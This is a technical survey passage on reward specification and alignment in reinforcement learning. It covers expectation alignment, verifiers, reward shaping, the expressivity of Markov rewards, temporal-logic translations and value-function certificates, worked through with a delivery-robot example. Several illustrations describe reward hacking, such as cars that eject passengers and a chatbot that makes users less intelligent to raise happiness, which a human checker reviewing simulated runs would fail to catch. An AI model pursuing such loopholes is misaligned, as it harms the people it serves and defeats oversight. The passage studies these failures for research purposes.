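A person may know what she wants to happen without having any reward function in mind. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, start from this case and represent her wishes as a set of expectations. Each one limits how often the agent visits certain states. It consists of a set of states, a relation such as ≥ or =, and a number between 0 and 1. "Never enter the stairwell" becomes

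$$\langle \{\text{stairwell}\}, =, 0 \rangle$$

The delivery owner's requirement is ⟨{goal}, ≥, 0.95⟩. Her task is undiscounted and every run ends either at the goal or with a breakage, so the frequency of the goal state is the probability of a delivery without breakage.

The person chooses a reward by imagining what the robot will do with it. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore distinguish the environment as she believes it to be from the one the robot is actually in. A reward is human-sufficient if every policy she thinks the robot might choose would meet her expectations in the environment she imagines. It is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the real environment violates an expectation there. An aligned reward, on this view, is one that is not misspecified:

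$$\text{for every } \pi \in \text{OPT}_{\text{real}}(R') \text{ and every expectation } e, \; \pi \text{ meets } e \text{ in the real environment}$$

Suppose the owner believes that the short route breaks the robot only twice in a hundred trips, and sets the step cost at 2. In her imagined environment the short route earns

$$0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 50 - 2 = 6.8$$

against 1.4 for the long route, and it delivers with probability 0.98. She has every reason to be satisfied with her reward. In reality the short route earns 2, which still beats 1.4, and the robot breaks one time in ten. With a step cost of 1 the same false belief would do no harm. She would expect the robot to take the short route and be surprised to see it take the long one, but it would deliver with probability 0.99.

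Sometimes no reward function works in both the environment a person imagines and the real one. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe an agent that can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The person writing the reward has confused the two switches. Any reward that gives the right result in the environment she imagines makes the agent press the wrong switch in reality, and any reward that works in reality looks wrong to her. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to look for a single true reward function behind the one she wrote. Her expectations apply in both environments, so they think the agent should try to infer and satisfy those.

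The switch example depends on the model's definition of reward as a function of the current state and action. The agent can't act in the end states, so the person can reward only the pressing of a switch. If she could reward arrival in the safe state, the same reward would work in both environments. The example is a good argument for rewarding outcomes, but weaker evidence that a shared reward is often impossible.

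The robot may also be unable to meet an expectation, whatever it does. On the day when wet leaves raise the long route's breakdown rate to 0.06, its probability of delivering is at most 0.94, so every reward function is misspecified. Mechergui and Sreedharan want the robot to recognise such cases.

The paper gives two reasons why the owner doesn't just give the robot her list of expectations. A reward is often much shorter to write down, and her list may leave out states she wrongly believes are impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table.

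### Judging runs with a verifier

Other requirements are easier to state as a judgement on a whole run. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, define an alignment verifier as a function R_a that takes a sequence of states and returns 1 if the sequence is in line with human interests and 0 if it is not. A reward function is then an (ε, δ)-aligned objective if every policy whose expected return is within ε of the best satisfies

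$$P_\pi[R_a = 1] \ge 1 - \delta$$

The number δ is the tolerated probability of a bad run, and ε allows for imperfect training. Most earlier descriptions of the alignment problem can be read as the special case in which δ and ε are both zero.

Suppose the verifier accepts exactly the runs that end in an unbroken delivery, and δ = 0.05. A robot that takes the short route with probability q and the long route otherwise delivers with probability 0.99 − 0.09q, so it fails the 0.95 requirement once q exceeds 4/9. At q = 4/9, its expected return is below the best by 2.4 × 4/9, or about 1.07. Waiting lowers the return further without changing the delivery rate, so it can't make the robot fail with a smaller loss of return. The default reward is therefore (ε, 0.05)-aligned for every ε up to about 1.07.

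With a step cost of 1.7, the long route is still the only optimal policy, but it earns only 0.3 more than the short one, and the largest permissible ε falls to about 0.13. A training run that ends 0.2 below the optimum could now produce a robot that delivers only 93 times in 100. Definitions based only on optimal policies do not distinguish between the two step costs.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fleet of self-driving cars whose reward penalises accidents, driving below the legal speed and jerky movement. They imagine all the cars stopping until the passengers step out, then locking their doors and driving empty along the highway at exactly the speed limit. A person who saw this would reject it at once, but the reward has no term for carrying passengers.

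They are still dissatisfied with their own definition, because the result depends on which consequences the verifier considers. If a self-driving fleet works exactly as designed but the drivers who lose their jobs riot, a verifier that takes the riots into account will reject the runs, and the reward will count as misaligned. They regard the riots as a side effect that any technology might have, and propose judging alignment only within a simulator in which the agent trains. This makes the definition easier to apply, but harms outside the simulator must then be judged by other means.

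### Which definition implies which

Suppose the default reward is the owner's R and she expects a delivery rate of 0.95. The table compares five rewards the robot might train on. The last column gives the largest ε for which each reward is (ε, 0.05)-aligned.

| Training reward R' | Orders all gambles as R does | OPT(R') ⊆ OPT(R) | Every optimal policy delivers with probability ≥ 0.95 | Largest ε |
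|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 goal, −100 broken, −2 per step | yes | yes | yes | 2.13 |
| +10 goal, −50 broken, −0.5 per step | no | yes | yes | 1.73 |
| +1 goal, nothing else | no | no | yes | 0.04 |
| +10 goal, −50 broken, −2 per step | no | no | no | none |
| 0 everywhere | no | no | no | none |

A reward that orders all gambles as R does, from every starting state, has the same optimal policies as R, so any reward that meets Knox's standard also meets the one used by Brown and colleagues. The second row shows that the converse fails. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, the best policy is the same as under the owner's reward, but the ranking of two other policies is reversed. The dawdling robot that waits three times on average scores 5.9 and the short route 3.5, while under the owner's reward they score 2.4 and 3.

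Neither standard guarantees that the robot meets an expectation, because both only compare R' with R. If the owner's reward had a step cost of 2, a robot trained on that reward would satisfy both standards and still take the short route. Her reward would then contradict her 0.95 expectation, and she would have to decide which one she meant.

Meeting the expectation does not imply OPT(R') ⊆ OPT(R) either. Under the reward in the third row, every policy that eventually takes the long route is optimal. All of these policies deliver with probability 0.99, but the owner's reward penalises those that take longer than necessary.

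For a requirement like the 0.95 one, expectation alignment is equivalent to the verifier's definition with ε = 0. In general they differ, because expectations concern average frequencies and a verifier checks individual runs. If the order of events matters, the verifier can determine it directly from the run, while an expectation can capture it only with extra states that record what has already happened. An objective that is aligned for a positive ε is also aligned for every smaller ε, including zero.

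### Rescaling and shifting a reward

Designers often adjust rewards to make training faster or more stable, and rechecking alignment after every edit would be tedious. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number preserves alignment under all of the definitions, because it multiplies every expected return by that number and so keeps their order. Only the margin ε has to be rescaled. In the first row of the table, for example, doubling the default reward doubles the margin.

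Adding a constant to the reward for every step looks equally harmless. But if a run lasts T steps and the constant is k, the undiscounted return becomes

$$G' = G + kT$$

so long runs gain more than short ones. Knox notes that such a shift preserves the optimal policies if all possible runs from each state have the same length, which excludes the usual tasks that end in success or failure.

If the owner adds 2 to the delivery robot's reward for every step, the reward per step changes from −1 to +1. The short route's return is now 5 and the long route's is 13.4. Waiting once before taking the long route gives 14.4, and each further wait adds another point, so the robot does best by waiting forever. Adding only 1 makes the reward per step 0, so waiting no longer lowers the return. Subtracting 1 makes it −2, and the short route becomes optimal. The long route remains the only optimal policy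 for shifts strictly between −0.8 and 1.

If every run lasted exactly ten steps, and the robot kept collecting the +2 bonus at each step even after reaching the goal or breaking, the bonus would add 20 to every return and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

### Shaping with a potential

An agent that receives a reward only at the end of a long task may take a long time to find it. Designers therefore add rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

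Suppose every move gives a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this without end. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move back, the two moves total −2, as they did before the shaping.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state, and adds to each step from s to s' the shaping reward

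$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Every optimal policy for the new reward is then optimal for the old one, and vice versa. The proof for a single run takes one line. Over a run with states s₀ to s_N, the shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The term Φ(s₀) depends only on where the run starts, so the agent can do nothing about it. If the run never ends and γ is below 1, the other term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded.

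If the run does end, the last potential remains, and the agent's choices can affect it. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) has a counterexample with two end states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10; the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The agent receives 100 + 10γ for the first or 1,000γ for the second, so it chooses the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including runs that the designer cuts off after a fixed number of steps.

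The same thing can happen at the depot. If the designer gives the broken state a potential of 30 and the goal a potential of 0, the penalty for breaking is effectively 20 instead of 50. The sum of goal reward and penalty drops to 30, below the required 33.3, and the robot takes the short route. If both potentials are zero, the shaping subtracts the same number from the return of every run that leaves the depot, so the order of the routes cannot change.

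Klassen also lists the condition that every policy in an undiscounted task must eventually reach an end state. A robot that can wait forever violates it. This does no harm under the default reward, because endless waiting still loses 1 per step. Without the step cost, the long route earns 9.4 and endless waiting earns 0. If shaping then gives the depot a potential of 10 and both end states a potential of zero, the long route earns −0.6. Waiting still earns 0 because each wait starts and ends at the depot, so waiting forever becomes the best policy.

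Where the conditions hold, potential-based shaping lowers every policy's expected return from a given state s by the same Φ(s), so it preserves the optimal policies and the gap between every other policy and the best one. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves that the shaping also preserves the ordering over distributions of runs, provided they share a distribution of starting states. If their starting distributions differ, some potential will reverse the order. A designer therefore can't rely on shaped returns to compare runs from the depot with runs from a second site.

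Ng and colleagues also showed a partial converse. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, additive shaping that doesn't come from a potential isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. The online chapter *Reward Shaping* notes that their proof needs an assumption about the transitions, and that Evan Porteus described related transformations in 1975. In a known environment, many other changes to the reward are safe. For example, the long route stays optimal when the robot's step penalty rises from 1 to 1.5, but checking this requires the 33.3 condition, which depends on the breakdown rates and route lengths.

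### Adding the verifier to the reward

If a perfect verifier existed, there would seem to be an easy way to align almost any reward. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that one can replace R by

$$R + c\,(R_a - 1)$$

with a very large number c. (This c is a penalty on a whole run, separate from the step cost.) Acceptable runs keep their return and unacceptable ones lose c. Take the robot with a step cost of 2, which prefers the short route by 2 to 1.4. If the verifier rejects every run without an unbroken delivery, the routes earn 2 − 0.1c and 1.4 − 0.01c, and the long route wins as soon as c exceeds about 6.7.

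Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this construction trivial and say the hard part is writing R_a as an efficient computer function when people have only an intuitive notion of it. The construction also makes assumptions that are easier to overlook. The verifier evaluates a run from its full sequence of states, so the system that assigns the reward must be able to observe everything that matters, including whatever the robot's own sensors miss. The penalty must also outweigh any reward a bad run can accumulate. If each step gives +1, the robot can offset any finite penalty c by waiting long enough.

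A large c also makes gaps in the verifier more harmful. Suppose there is no step cost and the verifier rejects only breakdowns, so it accepts a robot that never leaves the depot. The long route earns 9.4 − 0.01c and waiting forever earns 0, so the robot never delivers anything once c exceeds 940.

A person can stand in for the missing function. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if someone watches at least

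$$\frac{\ln(1/\nu)}{\delta}$$

simulated runs of a policy and correctly judges all of them acceptable, then with confidence 1 − ν the policy produces a bad run with probability at most δ. For δ = ν = 0.05 that is 60 runs, in line with the owner's earlier test of 59 deliveries. They want the runs to come from a simulator, because producing them in the real world could itself be dangerous. This approves one policy and leaves open whether the reward is aligned.

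It also relies on the person noticing what is wrong. In one hypothetical example, a chatbot learns from conversations with hundreds of millions of people, is rewarded for making them happy, and finds that people are happier when they are less intelligent. If the simulator has no variable for intelligence, someone checking the simulated runs would see only cheerful conversations and approve every one.

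## Can every specification be turned into a reward function?

No program can translate every precise specification into an aligned reward function for every environment. An owner might want such a program so that she never has to choose the numbers herself. Which specifications a program can translate depends on whether the reward can be based on past events, whether later rewards count for less, and what information the program has about the environment.

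### Tasks without a Markov reward

Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests this idea for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. The paper considers three types of task. In the first, the designer names a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if all of them are optimal and all others are worse. In the second, she ranks policies, perhaps putting the long route above the short one and both above waiting forever. In the third, she ranks runs of a fixed length. The paper finds tasks of each type that no Markov reward can express.

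One of their examples is a grid in which the agent must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A smaller version shows what goes wrong. Suppose a robot passes two pillars in a row, each on the left (L) or on the right (R), and either choice brings it to the same place. The owner accepts LL and RR but no mixture. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for passing the first and second pillar, the returns are

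$$V(LL) = r_1(L) + \gamma r_2(L), \qquad V(RR) = r_1(R) + \gamma r_2(R)$$

$$V(LR) = r_1(L) + \gamma r_2(R), \qquad V(RL) = r_1(R) + \gamma r_2(L)$$

and therefore

$$V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)$$

If LL and RR are both optimal, neither mixture can earn more than they do, so both must earn the same and are optimal too. The argument also works for longer tasks, because a policy that is optimal from the start must choose an optimal action in every state it reaches. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal and both reach every state, then both actions are optimal in every state, and so is any mixture of them.

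Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may earn different amounts as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. A reward function can meet this standard if the owner objects only to RR. Without discounting, a reward of 1 for each pass on the left gives 2 to LL, 1 each to LR and RL, and 0 to RR. No reward function can meet it for her original task, because LL and RR can't both earn more than LR and RL when the two pairs have the same total.

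To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to what people want, but the result shows that the problem isn't limited to a few contrived cases. In a known, finite environment, a designer can use a linear program to construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists, in polynomial time.

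### What the owner's preferences must be like

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between histories, and gambles over histories, instead of policies. They identify five conditions that these preferences must meet. Four come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: the owner can compare any two gambles, if only to say that she is indifferent.
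- Transitivity: her preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four conditions already guarantee a utility for every history. The reward for a step could then be the change in utility that the step brings, but computing it might require remembering everything that has happened. The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes this need. It requires that putting the same transition t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which depends only on t. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when there is a Markov reward r with

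$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where u is the utility and t·h is the history h with t in front. The discount factor may differ between transitions.

If the delivery owner cares only about the 0.95 threshold, her preferences violate independence. She is indifferent between a robot that delivers with probability 0.99 and one that delivers with probability 0.95. Now suppose that, in both cases, there is a 0.02 probability that a thief takes the robot before it sets off. The first robot then delivers with probability 0.9702 and still passes, while the second delivers with probability 0.931 and fails, so she is no longer indifferent. No reward function can represent such preferences, even one with unlimited memory. Most translations from logic therefore aim to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. If the highest achievable probability is at least 0.95, a policy that achieves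 it also meets the threshold.

A deadline violates the fifth condition. Suppose the parcel must arrive within five steps. Waiting one step before a four-step delivery still gets it there on time, so the delivery is better than a breakdown by as much as before, and γ for waiting must be 1. Waiting one step before a five-step delivery makes it late, and so no better than a breakdown, which means γ for waiting must be 0. Adding a clock to the state removes the conflict, because waiting at different times then counts as different transitions.

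Bowling and colleagues neither accept nor reject the reward hypothesis. Their theorem makes the answer depend on whether people's goals meet its conditions, and they mention justice and mercy as values that a person may be unable to compare. They also criticise defining a goal as a set of policies. In one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent can never reach. The two policies produce identical histories, so it is hard to see why anyone would need a reward that separates them. This criticism doesn't apply to the pillars, where the owner's preference at the second pillar depends on what the robot did at the first. The fifth condition excludes that kind of dependence.

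### Adding memory to the reward

A reward machine can handle the pillars. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a finite automaton that follows the run and has a separate reward function for each of its states. For the pillars, the automaton records which side of the first one the robot passed, and gives a reward of 1 if the robot passes the second on the same side. LL and RR then both earn 1, while LR and RL earn nothing. For a robot that must visit a shelf before the goal, the machine rewards reaching the goal only after it has recorded a visit to the shelf. If the agent can also observe the machine's state, the reward is Markov again, in an enlarged environment.

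*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares formalisms by the policy rankings they can produce. Reward machines and LTL can both produce rankings that Markov rewards cannot, but Markov rewards can also produce some that LTL cannot. For example, when the policy and environment are both deterministic, an LTL formula is either true or false of the resulting run, so it can divide policies into two groups but can't rank three policies in strict order.

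### From a formula to a reward

As Alur and colleagues describe it, the usual way to train an agent on a temporal-logic formula starts by combining an automaton with the environment, as in model checking. The engineer then attaches rewards to the transitions of the combined model, which is the difficult part, and runs a standard learning algorithm on the model.

Giving a reward of 1 for each accepting transition of a Büchi automaton can favour the wrong policy. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) point out that the automaton requires infinitely many accepting transitions, but how often they occur doesn't matter. They compare a policy that is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps with one that, with probability 0.5, makes one at every step and, with probability 0.5, never makes any. The first policy is better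 because it always satisfies the requirement. With γ = 0.99, though, its discounted reward is about 9.6, while the second policy's is 50 on average. Raising γ towards 1 doesn't help, since the second policy still earns about five times as much.

Hahn and colleagues solve this by turning the task into reaching a target. Each accepting transition ends the run with a small probability 1 − ζ, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only if the run ends this way. An agent that keeps making accepting transitions is certain to collect this reward eventually, however rare the transitions are. The first policy is now correctly worth 1 and the second 0.5.

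The number ζ must be close enough to 1. Suppose a patrolling robot completes a round with probability 0.999 and otherwise breaks, and each completed round is an accepting transition. It will certainly break at some point, so its probability of patrolling forever is 0. With ζ = 0.99 its expected reward is nevertheless

$$\frac{0.999 \times 0.01}{1 - 0.999 \times 0.99} \approx 0.91$$

because the run will probably end with a reward before the robot breaks. A cautious policy that patrols forever with probability 0.8 and breaks in its first round otherwise earns only 0.8, so the agent chooses the wrong one. With ζ = 0.9999 the reckless policy falls to about 0.09 and the cautious one stays at 0.8. Choosing ζ safely requires some idea of how rarely the robot breaks.

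The method also needs the right kind of automaton. For example, no deterministic Büchi automaton can express the requirement that the robot eventually stay at the depot forever. Nothing in a run so far shows whether the robot has left the depot for the last time. Hahn and colleagues use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which have two parts, the first with no accepting transitions. At some point the agent may move the automaton to its second part, which amounts to predicting that the robot will not leave again. From then on, every step at the depot is accepting, and leaving it leads to a dead end. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) includes this choice in the combined model by pairing each of the agent's actions with a choice of the automaton's next state.

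### Why Rabin automata fail without extra memory

Earlier methods used deterministic Rabin automata. A Rabin condition consists of pairs of good and bad transitions. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the good transitions occur infinitely often and the bad ones only finitely often. In 2014, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed rewarding the good transitions of a pair and penalising the bad ones. Hahn and colleagues show that this method can fail to find the optimal policy.

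Choosing different reward values would not fix this. Suppose that, from some point on, the robot must use only one of two loading bays, A or B. A Rabin automaton with one state and two pairs expresses this requirement, so a reward based on the automaton alone can depend only on which bay the robot has just used. If A gives the higher reward, consider an environment with two buttons, one that always sends the robot to B and one that sends it to A or B at random. The random button earns more at any discount factor, but a robot that keeps pressing it will keep switching between the bays, which violates the requirement. If B gives the higher reward, the same happens with A and B swapped. If the rewards are equal, both buttons earn the same, so an optimal policy may use the random one and violate the requirement.

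A 2022 paper by Hahn and colleagues proves the general result that Rabin automata cannot serve as a direct basis for rewards without extra memory. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) cites it when calling the translation from Rabin automata to rewards "difficult, if not impossible". In the example, the robot has to declare which bay it will use, and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton provides the missing memory by recording that declaration.

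### Discounting in an unknown environment

Requirements that only ask the agent to reach a goal avoid the difficulties of infinite repetition, but discounting can distort them too. Suppose the delivery robot receives 1 for reaching the goal and nothing else. Without discounting, its expected return is exactly its probability of delivering. With a discount factor γ, the short route earns 0.9 and the long route earns 0.99γ³, since its outcome arrives three steps later. The long route wins if

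$$\gamma^3 > \frac{0.9}{0.99}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \gamma > 0.969$$

If the long route took 40 steps, the exponent would be 39 and γ would have to exceed about 0.9976. With γ = 0.99, the 4-step route earns 0.96, which is more than the short route earns. A 40-step route earns only 0.67, which is less than the short route earns, although it is just as likely as the 4-step route to deliver the parcel.

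An engineer who knew the length of the route could choose γ accordingly. In reinforcement learning, however, the transition probabilities are usually unknown, and they can make a route arbitrarily slow without adding a single state. Replace the long route by a stiff door that opens with probability p at each push, after which the robot immediately delivers with probability 0.99 and breaks otherwise. This route earns more than the short one if

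$$\gamma > \frac{1 - 1.1p}{1 - p}$$

For p = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.989, and for p = 0.01 it is about 0.99899. As p approaches 0 the threshold approaches 1, so every fixed γ below 1 is too low for some door.

A penalty for breaking solves the problem only if the short route breaks the robot often enough. With +1 for the goal and −20 for a breakdown, a short route that breaks the robot one time in ten earns 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. The stiff door earns 0.79 times some positive discount, so it earns more for every p above 0. If the short route broke the robot only twice in a hundred trips, it would earn 0.98 − 0.4 = 0.58, and a sufficiently stiff door would earn less, even though it still offers the higher probability of delivery. A larger penalty would fail in the same way at a lower breakdown rate.

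Alur and colleagues prove that no translation from LTL to discounted reward machines works for every formula if it is not given the transition probabilities. The translation receives the states, the actions, the starting state, the labels and the formula. It must return a reward whose optimal policies all maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. In a related result for Markov rewards, Abel and colleagues had shown that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

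A translation has more freedom if it can also modify the environment, as when Hahn and colleagues let runs end at random. But Alur and colleagues show that some requirements still have no robust translation, meaning one where policies that are nearly optimal for the reward are also nearly optimal for the original requirement. With discounted rewards, this is true even of "eventually reach the goal" and "never break". They also note that a method with an adjustable parameter may come with a proof that some value works but no explanation of how to compute it.

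### What an agent can learn from a finite number of samples

These results concern translating a formula into a reward. An agent could instead learn directly from the formula, but *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that this doesn't remove the difficulty. The paper's criterion is a "probably approximately correct" guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the highest achievable. In every environment, the number of samples must stay within a bound fixed in advance, which is a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

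Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, which means that a fixed number of initial steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Reach the goal within ten steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the goal" is not, because a run that hasn't reached the goal yet may still do so. "Never break" isn't finitary either, because a robot that hasn't broken yet may still break later.

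Their proof uses a pair of environments that look alike until something rare happens. Imagine a robot in front of two stiff doors, one leading to the goal and the other to a stairwell, with no sign to show which is which. Each push opens the chosen door with probability p. Until a door opens, the robot has learned nothing about which one to choose and can only guess. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

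$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

samples. For δ = 0.05 this is 230 pushes if p = 0.01, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as one likes, no number fixed in advance is enough for every environment. Tests of several existing algorithms on such environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, agreed with the theorem: each environment needed only finitely many samples for good results, but the number rose steeply as p fell.

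Algorithms for discounted rewards have such guarantees because discounting makes distant events unimportant. With γ = 0.99 and p of one in a million, pushing the right door until it opens has a discounted value of about 0.0001. An agent that chooses the stairwell is therefore almost optimal under discounting, even though it has failed completely by the owner's measure.

The owner can restore a guarantee by changing the requirement or supplying more information. She can add a deadline, which makes the requirement finitary, although the automaton must then count steps. She can also supply a lower bound on the transition probabilities. If she knows that p is at least 0.01, the robot can't be stuck in front of the doors for very long without learning something, and γ = 0.999 is high enough for the earlier choice between the stiff door and the short route. Yang and colleagues also mention an algorithm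 that returns the best ε it can certify within a time budget, but that ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

A designer can also replace discounting with the long-run average reward per step. A robot that receives 1 at every step after reaching the goal then has an expected average equal to its probability of delivering, whether the route takes 4 steps or 40. A single reward does not change a long-run average, but a reward machine can record a one-time event and keep giving rewards for it. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) uses average reward and reward machines to translate every ω-regular requirement while preserving optimal policies. The ω-regular requirements are those that Büchi automata can express, and they include every LTL formula. The paper also gives an algorithm that learns an optimal policy in the limit. This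 does not contradict the negative results, because the rewards are not discounted and the algorithm has no guaranteed bound on the number of samples it needs.

### Postponing a task forever

One useful effect of discounting is that it gives the agent a reason to start. Without it, the delivery robot that receives 1 at the goal loses nothing by waiting one step before it takes the long route. Waiting leaves the robot in the same situation, so if it always picks an action with the highest value, it may wait at every step and never deliver the parcel, even though each wait is optimal if the robot goes on to deliver it.

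*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., May 2026) gives a minimal example of a policy that maximises value at every step but never completes its task. The agent can move to either of two states, 0 and 1, at any time and must eventually reach state 1. Since it can always do so on the next step, every action has the highest possible value, and the policy can choose state 0 every time. The value function is exactly right, so more accurate learning would not prevent the failure.

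So and colleagues study systems without randomness and score a whole run by how well it satisfies the formula, rather than by adding up rewards. For "always", the score is the worst value along the run, and for "eventually", it is the best. Their policies use the run's history, compute the earliest time at which the agent can reach the best score, and keep to that time. They prove these policies optimal for a large class of formulas, including "keep one condition true until another holds" and requirements to do this repeatedly. Their proofs do not cover the delivery robot, because its routes have random outcomes.

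So and colleagues also use the value function to filter another controller's actions. The filter lets an action through if the agent could still satisfy the specification afterwards, and replaces it otherwise. This keeps success possible, but the controller may still postpone the task indefinitely. They prove that the filter guarantees success if the formula contains no "until", or if every "until" in it has a deadline.

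They tested the method on a grid where two agents had to collect gear and a key, visit wood and a saw repeatedly, and always stay exactly two cells apart. With the full filter, the agents satisfied the specification even when one agent's controller was trying to fetch coffee or tea. A filter that enforced only the safety rules left them deadlocked. In a test with a small Crazyflie drone, only the flight with the full filter satisfied the specification. Both specifications contain tasks without a deadline, so these successes do not follow from the filter's guarantee.

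### Value functions as certificates

Rewards can also help an engineer prove something about an existing policy. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (May 2026), Abate, Contro and colleagues design rewards for which the policy's value function yields a certificate. The certificate is of the same family as the supermartingale used for the icy junction, but it covers all ω-regular requirements. These consist of conditions called Streett pairs, which have the form "if the run visits A infinitely often, it also visits B infinitely often".

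For each pair, the certificate is a non-negative function W over states. Its expected value at the next step must fall by at least a fixed amount from states in A but not in B, must not rise from states outside both sets, and may rise freely from states in B. Since W can't fall below zero, a run that keeps returning to A must also keep returning to B, with probability 1.

In the first design, the agent receives 1 in every state of B, and also in every state from which the policy will never visit A or B again. If V is the resulting discounted value function, the certificate is

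$$W(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - V(s)$$

Suppose the robot crosses an icy junction with probability 0.8, slips back with probability 0.2 and never breaks. Let A contain every state and B only the goal, where the robot stays and collects 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the value is 10 at the goal and about 8.78 at the junction, so W is 0 at the goal and about 1.22 at the junction. After one step from the junction, the expected value of W falls to 0.2 × 1.22, or about 0.24, so the check succeeds and proves that the robot reaches the goal with probability 1.

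If the robot can also break at the junction, as in the original example, the broken state has a value of 0 and W is 10 there. W then stays at 10 forever, but the rule requires it to fall, so the check fails. This is the correct result, because the robot delivers with a probability of only 0.975. That is enough for an owner who requires 0.95, but these certificates can't show that the robot meets her requirement, because they prove only properties that hold with probability 1.

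The first design requires the engineer to know which states the policy can never leave again. The second avoids this by giving a positive reward in B, a penalty in the rest of A, and no discounting outside the two sets. Abate and colleagues say it needs only the specification, but their theorem also assumes a bound on how many steps the policy is expected to spend in A before reaching B, and the ratio of reward to penalty must be large enough for that bound. With a bound of 7 and γ = 0.99, the reward must be at least about 8.4 times the penalty. The bound depends on the policy and the environment, so the engineer still must know something about both.

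They prove both results for finite, countably infinite and continuous state spaces, but their experiments use a 20-by-20 grid. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight specifications, they tested one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not, computing the value functions exactly from the known transition probabilities. Every satisfying policy produced a valid certificate, and none of the others did. The model checker PRISM confirmed all sixteen verdicts.

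In a continuous environment, a neural network would have to approximate the value function, and Abate and colleagues leave this case to future work. As with other learned certificates, the engineer would have to check the conditions across the whole region, and an approximation error could make the check fail even when the policy satisfies the specification.

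## Can a short test show that an agent is aligned with a person's reward function?

The owner of a delivery robot may want to ask it questions to find out whether it shares her priorities. She may not have built it, and may have no access to its network, no model of its surroundings and no model checker. Brown and colleagues designed their short test for this situation and compare it to a driving test.

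### The shortest test with bounded errors

A test T is a selection from the set 𝒯 of all questions the tester could ask, together with a rule for passing. Brown and colleagues look for the smallest such selection that keeps two kinds of error rare:

$$\min_{T \subseteq \mathcal{T}} |T| \quad \text{subject to, for every policy } \pi',$$

$$\Pr[\pi' \text{ passes } T] \le \delta_{\text{fpr}} \;\text{ if } \pi' \text{ is not } \varepsilon\text{-value aligned},$$

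$$\Pr[\pi' \text{ fails } T] \le \delta_{\text{fnr}} \;\text{ if } \pi' \text{ is } \varepsilon\text{-value aligned}$$

The first bound limits false positives, which are misaligned robots that pass, and the second limits false negatives, which are aligned robots that fail. Both are needed because a test with no questions could meet the first bound by failing every robot, or the second by passing every robot. Exact verification sets ε and both error rates to zero.

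The exact tests assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it acts optimally under its own reward function, and that this function can differ from the person's only in the weights of the features they share.

### The aligned reward polytope

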